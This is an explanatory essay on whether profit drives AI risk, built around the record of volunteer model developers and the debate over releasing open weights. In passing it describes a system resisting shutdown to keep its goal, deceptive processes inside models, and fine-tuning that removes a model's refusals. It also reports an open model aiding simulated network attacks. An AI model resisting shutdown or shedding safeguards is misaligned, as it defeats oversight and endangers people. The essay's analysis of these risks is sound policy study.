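# Volunteer and commons-based AI development as a test of whether profit drives AI risk

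## The volunteer groups, their models and the claim they are used to test

Since 2020, several groups that did not set out to make money have built large language models and given them away. A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions, draft essays or write computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the best-known models and charge for their use. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on a chat server, and BigScience, a collaboration of about a thousand researchers, put their models online for anyone to download. LAION, a German non-profit, did the same with collections of captioned pictures used to train image generators.

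Groups like these are noncommercial developers, a category that includes any volunteers, charity, university or state-funded institute building AI without aiming to profit from it. Their record is evidence in a dispute about the source of AI risk. Some writers mainly blame the profit motive, arguing that companies sacrifice safety as they race each other to market. If they are right, a developer with no shareholders and nothing to sell should take more care. Other writers think the danger comes from the technology, or from rivalry of every kind, and they expect no such difference.

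### The claim that profit drives the risk

The fullest statement of the claim comes from post-growth economists, who want rich countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from the AI alignment problem, which is that nobody yet has a reliable way to make an AI system behave as people intend. They argue that the economy has the same fault. Firms chase profit, data and market share, and the leading AI companies are in an arms race in which competition and speed conflict with safety. In their view, an AI system developed in such an economy would adopt its goal of endless growth, and if the system became far more capable than people, it might treat them as raw material for its own expansion.

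The last step is the weakest. Companies train language models to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, not to maximise GDP, and it is unclear how a model would acquire its owner's aim of making a profit. The earlier steps don't require the model to acquire that aim. A company can cut its safety tests short because a rival is about to launch, whatever its model has learned.

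O'Neill and colleagues propose converting the core AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies with a social purpose and collective ownership, or else nationalising the work or handing it to an international institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They would govern AI as a global commons, a resource that its users manage together, and would favour tools that help people with particular tasks over systems that act on their own. They expect these arrangements to make the risks much smaller, and cite research suggesting that cooperatives and not-for-profit businesses meet people's needs and respond to environmental problems better than shareholder-owned firms do. That research is only distantly related to how a laboratory decides whether to publish a model.

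Narrower versions of the claim concern financial incentives in AI development rather than the wider economy. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic, Dai, who wrote that where there are financial incentives "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise". The volunteers made a similar argument. In a post for its first anniversary, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that for-profit firms have reasons to play down risks and to discourage outsiders from probing their systems for security flaws. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 on similar reasoning. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* reproduces an interview in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said that a company with no shareholders to enrich could concentrate on what was best for humanity, and that OpenAI's AI would be free for everyone. OpenAI later took billions of dollars from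 Microsoft, and it never published GPT-3, the model that EleutherAI set out to copy.

Some critics of the profit motive also doubt the danger itself. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that talk of machines wiping out humanity serves the companies that spread it, because it justifies huge valuations and makes ordinary regulation look petty. He lists "commons-driven models" among the alternatives that people are already building. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has made a related argument for years. In an interview reported in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fear of technology is really fear of how capitalism will use it. Critics who hold this view can cite the volunteer projects as proof that AI can be built another way. They are less concerned with whether the volunteers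 were careful enough with dangerous models, because they doubt that the gravest danger is real.

### Those who deny it

Chiang had earlier suggested that when technology billionaires imagine a ruthless superintelligence, they are picturing their own companies. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts the likeness but argues that it gives no reason to think the machine harmless. Capitalism pursues money at the expense of everything else people value, he says, as evolution does with offspring and politics with electability, and a superintelligence might do the same with whatever goal it had. He adds that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry before Silicon Valley took it up. This answers the argument that AI risk is only a projection of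 capitalism, but not the more modest claim that AI is dangerous and that profit makes it more so.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the modest claim, at least for the most powerful systems. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no one knows how to align a superintelligence, so building one with present methods would end in catastrophe whoever did it. Its central sentence, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", which would include a charity. Profit can still affect whether someone tries to build a superintelligence, and an article on the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, counts the profit incentives of AI executives among the reasons to take the prospect seriously. But on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the builder's motive does not affect what happens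 once a superintelligence exists.

Another objection is that profit is only one of many incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people might gradually lose control of their institutions without AI systems plotting to take it. Companies lobby against regulation for the sake of future profits, states compete in AI research for economic and military advantage, and some individuals want AI companions and try to remove the stigma from having them. Without the companies, the other pressures would remain. A state program without shareholders can also cause a deadly accident, as when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people.

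Pinter (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* that markets can even hold the danger back a little. He models an economy in which firms give computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. As agents divert more, the computing power left for production becomes scarcer and earns more, which draws them back to authorised work. This restraint weakens when diversion also raises the risk of a loss that falls on everyone, because such a loss reduces the return on authorised production by more than it reduces the agent's reward for diversion. With plausible values, the economy settles at a fairly low level of diversion, but Pinter got those values by asking AI models for them, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. The model still gives a reason to doubt that market pressure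 can only increase the danger.

These accounts lead to different expectations of a developer with no profit motive. If profit is the problem, such a group should test its models for longer, hold back any that look dangerous, and feel no need to release before anyone else. If the technique is the problem, volunteers who train a model by the usual method will get the usual faults, however good their intentions. If rivalry and ambition are the problem, the group will find its own reasons to hurry. In EleutherAI's anniversary post, early member Jason Phang recalled that he and the others had aimed so high because it would be fun to succeed. The group's server also had a channel called "speedrun".

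O'Neill and colleagues could fairly object that a volunteer group inside the present economy meets only one of their conditions. They also want limits on inequality, an economy that aims at enough for all rather than constant growth, and an end to the arms race around the group. A careless volunteer project would therefore count heavily against the simpler view that removing the profit motive is enough, but it would not refute O'Neill and colleagues.

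### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A finished model is a file of numbers called parameters, or more commonly weights. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, an announcement from the French national research agency, CNRS, describes how BigScience's model, BLOOM, was trained. The program reads the beginning of a passage, predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights according to how well it did. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned about grammar, facts and style. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

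The first round of this training is pretraining, which costs far more than any later step. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, describe the result as a base model, which has a general command of language but is not specialized for any particular task. Developers then train the base model further, which is called fine-tuning. They may show it examples of instructions and good responses, reward it for answers that people prefer, and train it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the computing that pretraining takes, and anyone who has the weights can do it, including someone who wants to remove the refusals.

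OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let customers send it text and receive text back over the internet. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may withhold everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so others can see what went into it and, with enough money, reproduce it. EleutherAI published its models' weights, training data and training code. BigScience published BLOOM's weights and design, a log of its training and a catalogue of its data. It released BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which lets anyone use the model but forbids a list of harmful uses.

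If something goes wrong, a company that runs the model itself can refuse a customer, add a filter overnight, or switch the model off. A group that has published the weights can do none of this for the copies already downloaded. It can delete its own web page, but people who have the file can still pass it on or run it on a machine with no internet connection. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with six billion parameters takes up about 12 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Within a year of its founding, EleutherAI was celebrating more than 100,000 downloads, too many for anyone to trace, from Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most published models.

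### Misuse and misalignment

People who worry about AI have two kinds of harm in mind. Misuse is harm that a person does with a model, as when a swindler has it write ten thousand convincing letters and the model does exactly what the swindler wants. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the problem of preventing misalignment into parts. Developers may fail to specify what they want. Even if they specify it correctly, the system may learn some other goal in training. And a system with almost any goal may come to resist being shut down, because a shutdown would stop it from achieving that goal.

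The noncommercial record is mostly evidence about misuse. The models that EleutherAI and BigScience published in 2021 and 2022 continued text unreliably and were far too weak to carry out a plan against anyone. The serious harm to fear from them was harm that people might do with their help. The gravest outcome O'Neill and colleagues predict, a superintelligence that sees human beings as resources, is a case of misalignment, and no volunteer group has built anything that could test that prediction. The record can show how people behave when they hold something that others could misuse and have no financial stake in the decision to publish. It bears on misalignment only indirectly, through the research that the published models made possible and any progress they spurred in the field as a whole.

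### Peer production, and where training departs from it

Yochai Benkler, an American legal scholar, coined the term "commons-based peer production" for the way people built Wikipedia and the Linux operating system. Large numbers of people choose their own tasks, without being directed by managers or prices, and what they make is free for all to use. In his 2002 essay *Coase's Penguin*, Benkler explained when this works. The job has to divide into modules that people can do separately, many of them small enough to finish in a spare half-hour, and it has to take little effort to combine the modules and reject bad ones. An encyclopaedia meets these conditions almost perfectly, since a reader can correct one date in an article without touching the rest.

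Some of the work behind a language model meets these conditions too. EleutherAI's training text, the Pile, combined 22 separate collections, which different volunteers could gather and clean. Its test kit for language models also consists of many separate tasks. Phang, Bradley and colleagues, who are members of the group, compared its methods with Linux in *EleutherAI* (2022) and repeated the programmers' proverb that with enough people looking, all bugs are shallow.

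Pretraining BLOOM took several months on hundreds of graphics processors (the chips on which most AI runs), all working together in one French supercomputer. Each adjustment to the weights builds on every earlier one, so pretraining cannot be split into modules for volunteers to complete separately. Nor can anyone later correct part of the model as they would edit a paragraph of text. If the training text turns out to contain something it should not, the sure way to remove what the model learned from it is to train again from the start. Someone has to obtain the machine, settle the data and the design, and decide when to begin.

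Linåker and colleagues found the same pattern when they interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. Participation tends to be selective and centralised at first and to spread out after release, when thousands of people fine-tune the model or shrink it to run on smaller machines. They note that most open models come from teams that develop first and publish afterwards, and name EleutherAI and BigScience among the few that involved a community from the start. This centralisation is useful for testing the profit motive because the few people who control a language model's training run and its output can choose to withhold the weights, whereas no particular person could have decided to stop Wikipedia.

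### Three groups and their rules of entry

EleutherAI started as a joke that its members decided to take seriously. In the summer of 2020, just after OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, some enthusiasts on the chat service Discord noticed a paper that seemed to make training very large models feasible. Connor Leahy still had free use of Google's AI chips from an earlier project. According to EleutherAI's own history, he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group that July as a separate Discord server. It was for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, which meant training a new model from scratch to match its design and performance, though they did not expect to get very far.

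Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. Phang and colleagues describe the early participants as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. A member with an idea would run a few small experiments, recruit helpers, and then ask to use the group's computing, which Google and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied. Almost all of the discussion took place in public channels, where anyone could read months of past messages. Some people with no research background were leading projects within weeks. But volunteers lost interest and left work unfinished, and outsiders could publish ideas they had read on the server. Phang and colleagues also concede that, although the group thought hard about its major releases, it could not give the same scrutiny to everything members said in public. It relied on the community's good sense in handling information that might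 help someone do harm.

EleutherAI still works mainly on the server, but it became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers. It asks newcomers who mainly want to learn about AI to watch rather than take part.

BigScience was larger and more orderly. Hugging Face launched it in the spring of 2021 and coordinated it, so a company led the work on the best-known noncommercial model, BLOOM. Linåker and colleagues report over 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations. The contributors worked in an invitation-only group on Slack, a workplace chat service, so outsiders could not read their messages. They trained BLOOM on 46 human languages, 20 of them African, and 13 programming languages, whereas most large models of the time were trained on English text alone.

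LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) mainly made datasets. LAION-400M, from 2021, contained web addresses and captions for about 400 million images, and LAION-5B, from 2022, covered more than five billion. Users downloaded the images themselves. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on part of LAION-5B. LAION had a public Discord server, but according to Phang and colleagues, it made heavy use of private threads and did much of its research on a second, closed server until the work was ready to show.

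Phang and colleagues also write that EleutherAI was concerned with misalignment from the beginning, running a reading group and publishing a series of essays, while BigScience and LAION paid little or no attention to it. BigScience did have its licence, however, and LAION had released a detector for sexual images. This is EleutherAI's account of its peers and may favour EleutherAI, but it does show that "noncommercial developer" covers groups with quite different ideas of what could go wrong.

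### The models

The table compares the main releases of EleutherAI and BigScience with three company models from the same years. One is GPT-3, which was the model to match, and the other two are from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

| Release | Developer | Date | Size | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion parameters | No one; customers used it through OpenAI's service |
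| The Pile (training text) | EleutherAI | End of 2020 | 800 gigabytes | Anyone |
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | Anyone |
| GPT-J-6B | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Early 2022 | 20 billion parameters | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion parameters | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion parameters | Anyone, under a RAIL licence |
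| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion parameters | Researchers, on request; copies soon leaked |

GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B were each the largest published English-language models of GPT-3's general design when they appeared, excluding an older 11-billion-parameter model that performed badly. The bigger GPT-Neo had about one sixty-fifth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and its makers thought so little of it that they left the finished weights unreleased for months. According to EleutherAI, GPT-J-6B performed about as well as the smaller, 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. By mid-2021 the group had code that could train a model of GPT-3's full size, but a worldwide shortage of graphics processors left it waiting for hardware, and the largest model it trained had 20 billion parameters.

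Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, and they became less reliable over these three years. Meta trained LLaMA on far more text than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. BLOOM, the only model from either group to reach GPT-3's size, came out 26 months after GPT-3 and two months after Meta offered researchers its own model of that size.

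## The argument that open release serves safety

EleutherAI's founders believed advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and they gave models away partly for that reason. In a 2021 post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI answered objections to its plan to copy GPT-3 and publish the result. The group called AI safety one of the most important problems anyone could work on, if not the most important. After long discussion, it was "quite certain" that releasing such a model would do more good than harm.

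### The case in 2021

EleutherAI's first argument was that some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. One example is interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. OpenAI's customers could see only the text that GPT-3 wrote. Small models were a poor substitute for GPT-3, because some abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples, become noticeable only in large models. EleutherAI also thought that the first AI to transform society might be little more than a scaled-up transformer, the design that GPT-3 used. If so, lessons from a copy of GPT-3 might still apply to that AI.

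The group was also confident that a copy of GPT-3 would not cause a catastrophe. It reasoned that GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over, so models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". Researchers therefore had a chance to do their work before such models became that dangerous. GPT-3's record was reasonable evidence that a copy would not act against people on its own. It was weaker evidence about misuse, because OpenAI could cut off any customer.

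The post's boldest claim is that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published its paper on GPT-3. The paper showed that a simple, known method would produce a much better model if someone spent enough on it. "The only secret was that it was possible," EleutherAI wrote. It listed six other systems that well-funded groups had built, including the Chinese Wudao 2.0 and the Korean HyperCLOVA, and cited OpenAI's estimate that its lead over imitators was about six months at best. If volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. EleutherAI gave no calculation for the 99% and did not say how it would measure damage.

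The figure depends on another assumption, that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm. A government that learns from the paper that scaling works can pay to train its own model, so the paper gives it most of what it needs. A swindler with a laptop can't use the paper but can do a lot with the weights. Publishing the weights therefore adds almost no harm only if people like the swindler would cause almost none of the total.

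Finally, EleutherAI argued that society had to study propaganda and deceit and develop defences against them whether or not language models were available, because troll farms were already cheap and social media recommendation algorithms were already spreading falsehoods. It compared language models to Photoshop, saying that nobody had dealt with faked pictures by banning image editing. It dismissed withholding models as "security through obscurity". It also suspected companies of security theatre, since charging for access to a model costs them little and lets them claim credit for safety.

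Under the old rule against security through obscurity, engineers should repair a flaw rather than hide it. A company that withholds a model is hiding a tool, and the delay may give others time to repair the flaws that the tool would exploit. Withholding models made little difference to propaganda in 2021, because the attackers already had other tools.

### The alignment argument for GPT-NeoX-20B

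EleutherAI published the weights of its largest model on 9 February 2022, under a licence that allowed almost any use. In its announcement, EleutherAI (2022) called the model a research artifact and advised against using it in products without careful thought. That April, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) defended the release more fully in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describing it as the paper's most important contribution.

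Black and colleagues hoped the model would help two groups that often disagree: AI ethics researchers, who study the harm that present systems do, and alignment researchers, who worry mainly about future systems more capable than people. Alignment theorists had usually imagined a machine pursuing one consistent goal. A language model does not fit this picture well, because the aims it appears to pursue vary with the prompt and can contradict one another. Black and colleagues thought this raised new difficulties but might also allow new methods.

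Black and colleagues proposed using interpretability to find deceptive processes inside a model before it does any harm. They also suggested that a model trained on human writing might be able to judge the behaviour of other AI systems, because it picks up a good deal about human values from that writing. Researchers could have a model write out its reasoning, although Black and colleagues warned that the written reasoning might have little to do with how the model actually reaches a decision. Researchers could also have it play a character with a goal, and test whether the character seeks power less readily than an agent built to pursue that goal. A model might even help with alignment research itself, though Black and colleagues admitted that this could speed up AI development generally.

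To support such work, EleutherAI released copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps during its 150,000-step training, so that others could study how its behaviour developed. Anyone could download these, but running the finished model took two high-end consumer graphics cards or one professional card, and fine-tuning took far more. Black and colleagues acknowledged that wide access to models would also require wide access to computers.

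Black and colleagues expected the release of GPT-NeoX-20B to help safety researchers more than it helped anyone racing to build stronger AI. The leading laboratories already had better models, and by the authors' count this one was only the thirteenth-largest of its type. The people who stood to gain had less money and equipment. On misuse, the authors argued that any company or government able to pay for training was far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. They also pointed out that opponents of release had no objection to using large models themselves.

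An EleutherAI member gave a short version of this argument in the comments on a post by Hobbhahn and Räuker about whether safety work accelerates AI. A reply accepted that the model would help safety research, but pointed out that researchers with no interest in safety could use it too. The leading developers had stronger models and so would gain little from it, which partly answers this objection, but a company some way behind them might gain a lot.

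### Biderman's statement to the Senate

In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, told one of Senator Chuck Schumer's late 2023 meetings on AI policy that closed models are not safe and that their dangers are merely hidden. Millions of people were already using such models, and her main concern was who could check them.

Anyone can search the text EleutherAI used to train its models. Writers can find out whether their work is in it, and researchers can tell whether a model invented a sentence or copied it. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model, and Biderman said that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits. She objected to the wide use of systems that only their developers and developer-approved auditors can examine. She also said that the safety filters on popular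 products were much better at making a model look safe than at making it safe.

Biderman attributed the growing secrecy more to profit and legal risk than to caution. A few rich companies had made what she called a financial decision to stop sharing their research. Others told her that they would like to publish more about their training data but feared copyright claims. Biderman had a stake in the argument, as she was asking for more public funding for open research and described EleutherAI as the only American non-profit with the expertise to train very large models.

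Her criticism of the filters is a reason not to trust closed models, but it does not show that open ones are safer, because anyone who has the weights can usually remove the safeguards. Outsiders can also inspect some models without the weights being published. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models, most of them closed, since 2023. But according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), some safety research does need the weights, including some done by its own staff.

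There is also some tension in the claim that a few companies should not decide for everyone, because the volunteers who publish a model are a small group too, and people who would rather they had withheld it have no say. EleutherAI nevertheless held to its position when the US government asked for comments on open-weight models in 2024. According to the summary in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, it argued that restrictions would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit.

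### The release they would have refused

The 2021 post makes an exception for a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", which EleutherAI would not release because no one could know what it might be able to do. Such a model would be more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the group did not say at what size between the two it would stop releasing models. Black and colleagues also qualified their argument, writing that it "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and urged other developers to think carefully about what to release, how and when.

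Some readers missed these conditions. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, later started Conjecture, a safety company that does not publish its models by default. *The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position* accuses him of going from one extreme to the other without new evidence. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never favoured releasing everything, and the published arguments support him on this. He also said that it had withheld some discoveries because they might be dangerous.

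The exception still gives little practical guidance, because size is a poor measure of danger. Meta's LLaMA later outperformed GPT-3 at a fraction of the size, so a developer could release a far more dangerous model than GPT-3 with far fewer than a quadrillion parameters. The reason behind the exception is more useful. If nobody should publish a model whose abilities are unknown, a developer has to test it first, and should presumably withhold it if the tests find something dangerous.

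### The premises in 2025 and 2026

By that standard, the assurance that existing models could not cause a catastrophe has held up least well. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, solving problems in experiments and answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. On some of those questions, models scored up to 60% above AISI's expert baseline. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete hacking tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen.

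AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model kept pace with one of the best closed models up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so even completing the task would not have shown that the model could break into a well-protected company. Still, nobody could now argue that every existing model is safe to publish because it has been harmless so far, as EleutherAI argued about GPT-3.

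EleutherAI's claim that well-funded actors would catch up has held up much better. AISI's gap of four to seven months is close to the six months EleutherAI quoted in 2021. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley when Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, approached the performance of the best American models. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it well behind the leading models at hacking. It was still the best open model they had tested, and it helped with attacks without refusing.

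Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, says that rivals such as China can be slowed down. In a July 2026 statement, it argued that China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips, and that Chinese developers stay close partly through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. It wants tighter controls on both chips and distillation. Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour limits on its competitors, although it says it has never sought a ban on open weights. Its proposals might delay a determined state for longer, but they offer no way to stop it from eventually catching up.

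Delaying access to the technology is more useful now than it was in 2021. EleutherAI treated a six-month lead as a reason to give up on keeping the technology from anyone. AISI treats a similar period as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers obtain the same ability without safeguards. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a commentary on the 2026 dispute, says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

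It has also become harder to assume that a tiny minority of actors does nearly all the damage. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that unskilled, disturbed individuals may gain most from AI that makes mass killing easier, because they lack the skill to do it themselves. Very few people could still be responsible for most of the harm, but those capable of the worst would no longer be mainly those who could afford to train a model, and might include someone who had only downloaded one. In that case, most of the damage would come from publishing the weights, not the paper describing the method. The methods have also become less public. By 2023, Biderman was complaining that companies withheld essential details of their training even when they released the finished model.

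The argument about obscurity now works better for some kinds of attack than for others. Defenders can use a capable model to look for faults in software, and a company can repair them once they are found. But Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population would take years at best. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* similarly argues that openly releasing a model that can substantially help to make bioweapons would lead to high expected deaths, unless defences such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders reduced the danger. Nobody has tested these forecasts at anything like full scale.

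Researchers still need model weights, but they no longer depend on one group to publish them. In 2021, a new EleutherAI model could be the only one of its size whose internals academics were free to examine. To justify releasing a more dangerous model today, a developer has to name the research that existing open models cannot support. The argument that a release does not help the leading developers also holds only for models well behind theirs, and it weakens as open models catch up.

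Some companies have adopted a conditional case for open release much like EleutherAI's, but they rely on testing instead of a limit on model size. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes to test each model thoroughly, release it in stages while helping defenders prepare, and choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The company is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

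### EleutherAI's mission now

EleutherAI still says that decisions about this technology should not be left only to the employees of a few companies that develop it for profit. It calls the technology highly promising and potentially dangerous. It aims to advance interpretability and alignment research, keep the study of large models open to outsiders, and teach people about the risks. As other developers made models public, the group shifted its focus from training the largest open model to studying how models learn. In 2023 it released Pythia, a family of models, along with copies saved at different stages of training and the order in which each model saw its data.

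In July 2026, EleutherAI signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The letter repeats the argument that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, though it concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The other signatories include Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In 2021, EleutherAI had suspected large companies of using safety as an excuse to keep their models closed. By 2026, many of the same companies were defending openness, and some of them sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

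The clearest change is in EleutherAI's own research. The 2021 post proposed no safeguards for the model and said that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile. EleutherAI now has a research programme on safeguards that remain useful when anyone can download, inspect and fine-tune a model. It also runs a project with the research organisation FAR.AI on making open-weight models safer during pretraining, before anyone else can alter them.

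## The argument that release spreads what cannot be recalled

A developer can publish a withheld model later but can never take back weights it has published. Critics of open release think this difference should count heavily whenever nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. After publishing the weights, the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model.

### Losing sight of the users

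OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 forbade uses such as targeted political advertising. As Shevlane points out in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, OpenAI could enforce such rules by watching how customers used the model and cutting off anyone who broke them. EleutherAI could count the downloads of its models, but it could not see what people did with them.

Toby Shevlane, who studies AI policy, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them. A company that runs its model as a service can partly escape the dilemma by launching, watching what goes wrong and then restricting what customers may do. A group that publishes weights has to foresee the harm before release. The Hear This Idea interview *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* is about *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues,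 2023). The interviewer mainly asks when the harms of publishing would seriously outweigh the benefits, and whether anyone could see that point coming in time.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that governments will do little until someone causes limited harm with an open model, and will then ban such models in a panic. It argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, so the first attack should be small enough to serve as a warning. But a ban cannot recall the models already in circulation, so it would work only if those models are still fairly weak when the warning comes. The paper concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the warning might not come in time.

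*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which it says killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a higher chance or deadlier outbreaks.

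The author still thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which the author puts at roughly 30%. That judgement would change for models that could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. Even for less capable models, the author calls release by a company "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision. Otherwise, one developer would be accepting a large number of deaths on everyone's behalf, based on a very uncertain estimate.

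### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why a decision that any one of several people can take alone tends to go wrong. One of its examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two to hunt, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

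In their model, several agents can each take an action that affects everyone, and none can stop the others. Each wants to act only if the result would be good for all. None knows the true value of acting, so each estimates it, with random, independent errors. If the action is harmful, most agents may judge it correctly, but the one with the highest estimate determines whether it happens. Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

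If *V* is the true value of the action and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of *N* agents makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose ten groups could each publish a model whose release would do more harm than good, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With twenty groups, it would be about 88%. If one of the ten publishes, the other nine achieve nothing by holding back, because anyone who wants the model can get it from the group that published.

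This calculation does not depend on money. Bostrom and colleagues stress that self-interest does not cause the curse, since every agent in the model is trying to serve the common good. Ten charities with the same chance of error would produce the same 65% chance as ten companies.

Removing the profit motive could still change the numbers in the formula. If commercial pressure makes developers too optimistic about their own products, removing it might halve each group's chance of error to 5%, and the chance of a harmful release would fall to 40%. But if free code and donated computers then doubled the number of groups to twenty, that chance would rise again to 64%. Profit can also discourage publication. Companies may keep a model private to stay ahead of competitors, as Shevlane notes, but a volunteer group doesn't have that reason to withhold one.

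Another historical case in the paper is more like EleutherAI's than the rabbit case is. In the late 1970s, the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and published the mechanism, which reportedly only four governments then knew. The staff believed that secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were wrong.

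To avoid the curse, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence, or that each asks what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1, the typical size of an error, with four. Agents could also hold a majority vote and abide by the result. If the ten groups in the example did this, a majority would wrongly favour release only about once in 7,000 votes.

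American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. EleutherAI discussed its plans at length, but mostly among people who had joined because they wanted to build the model. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people never acquire an ability because they think it would be wrong to use it, so even a vote of every group able to train such a model would be skewed. The public, who would bear most of the harm, would have no vote either.

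### How far the curse applies

The 65% figure holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently, and AI developers do not. They read the same papers, run the same tests and argue with one another online. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%, the same as for a single group, and a majority vote would offer no protection. If they shared only some of their mistakes, the chance would be between 10% and 65%, and a majority vote would offer less protection than if their mistakes were independent.

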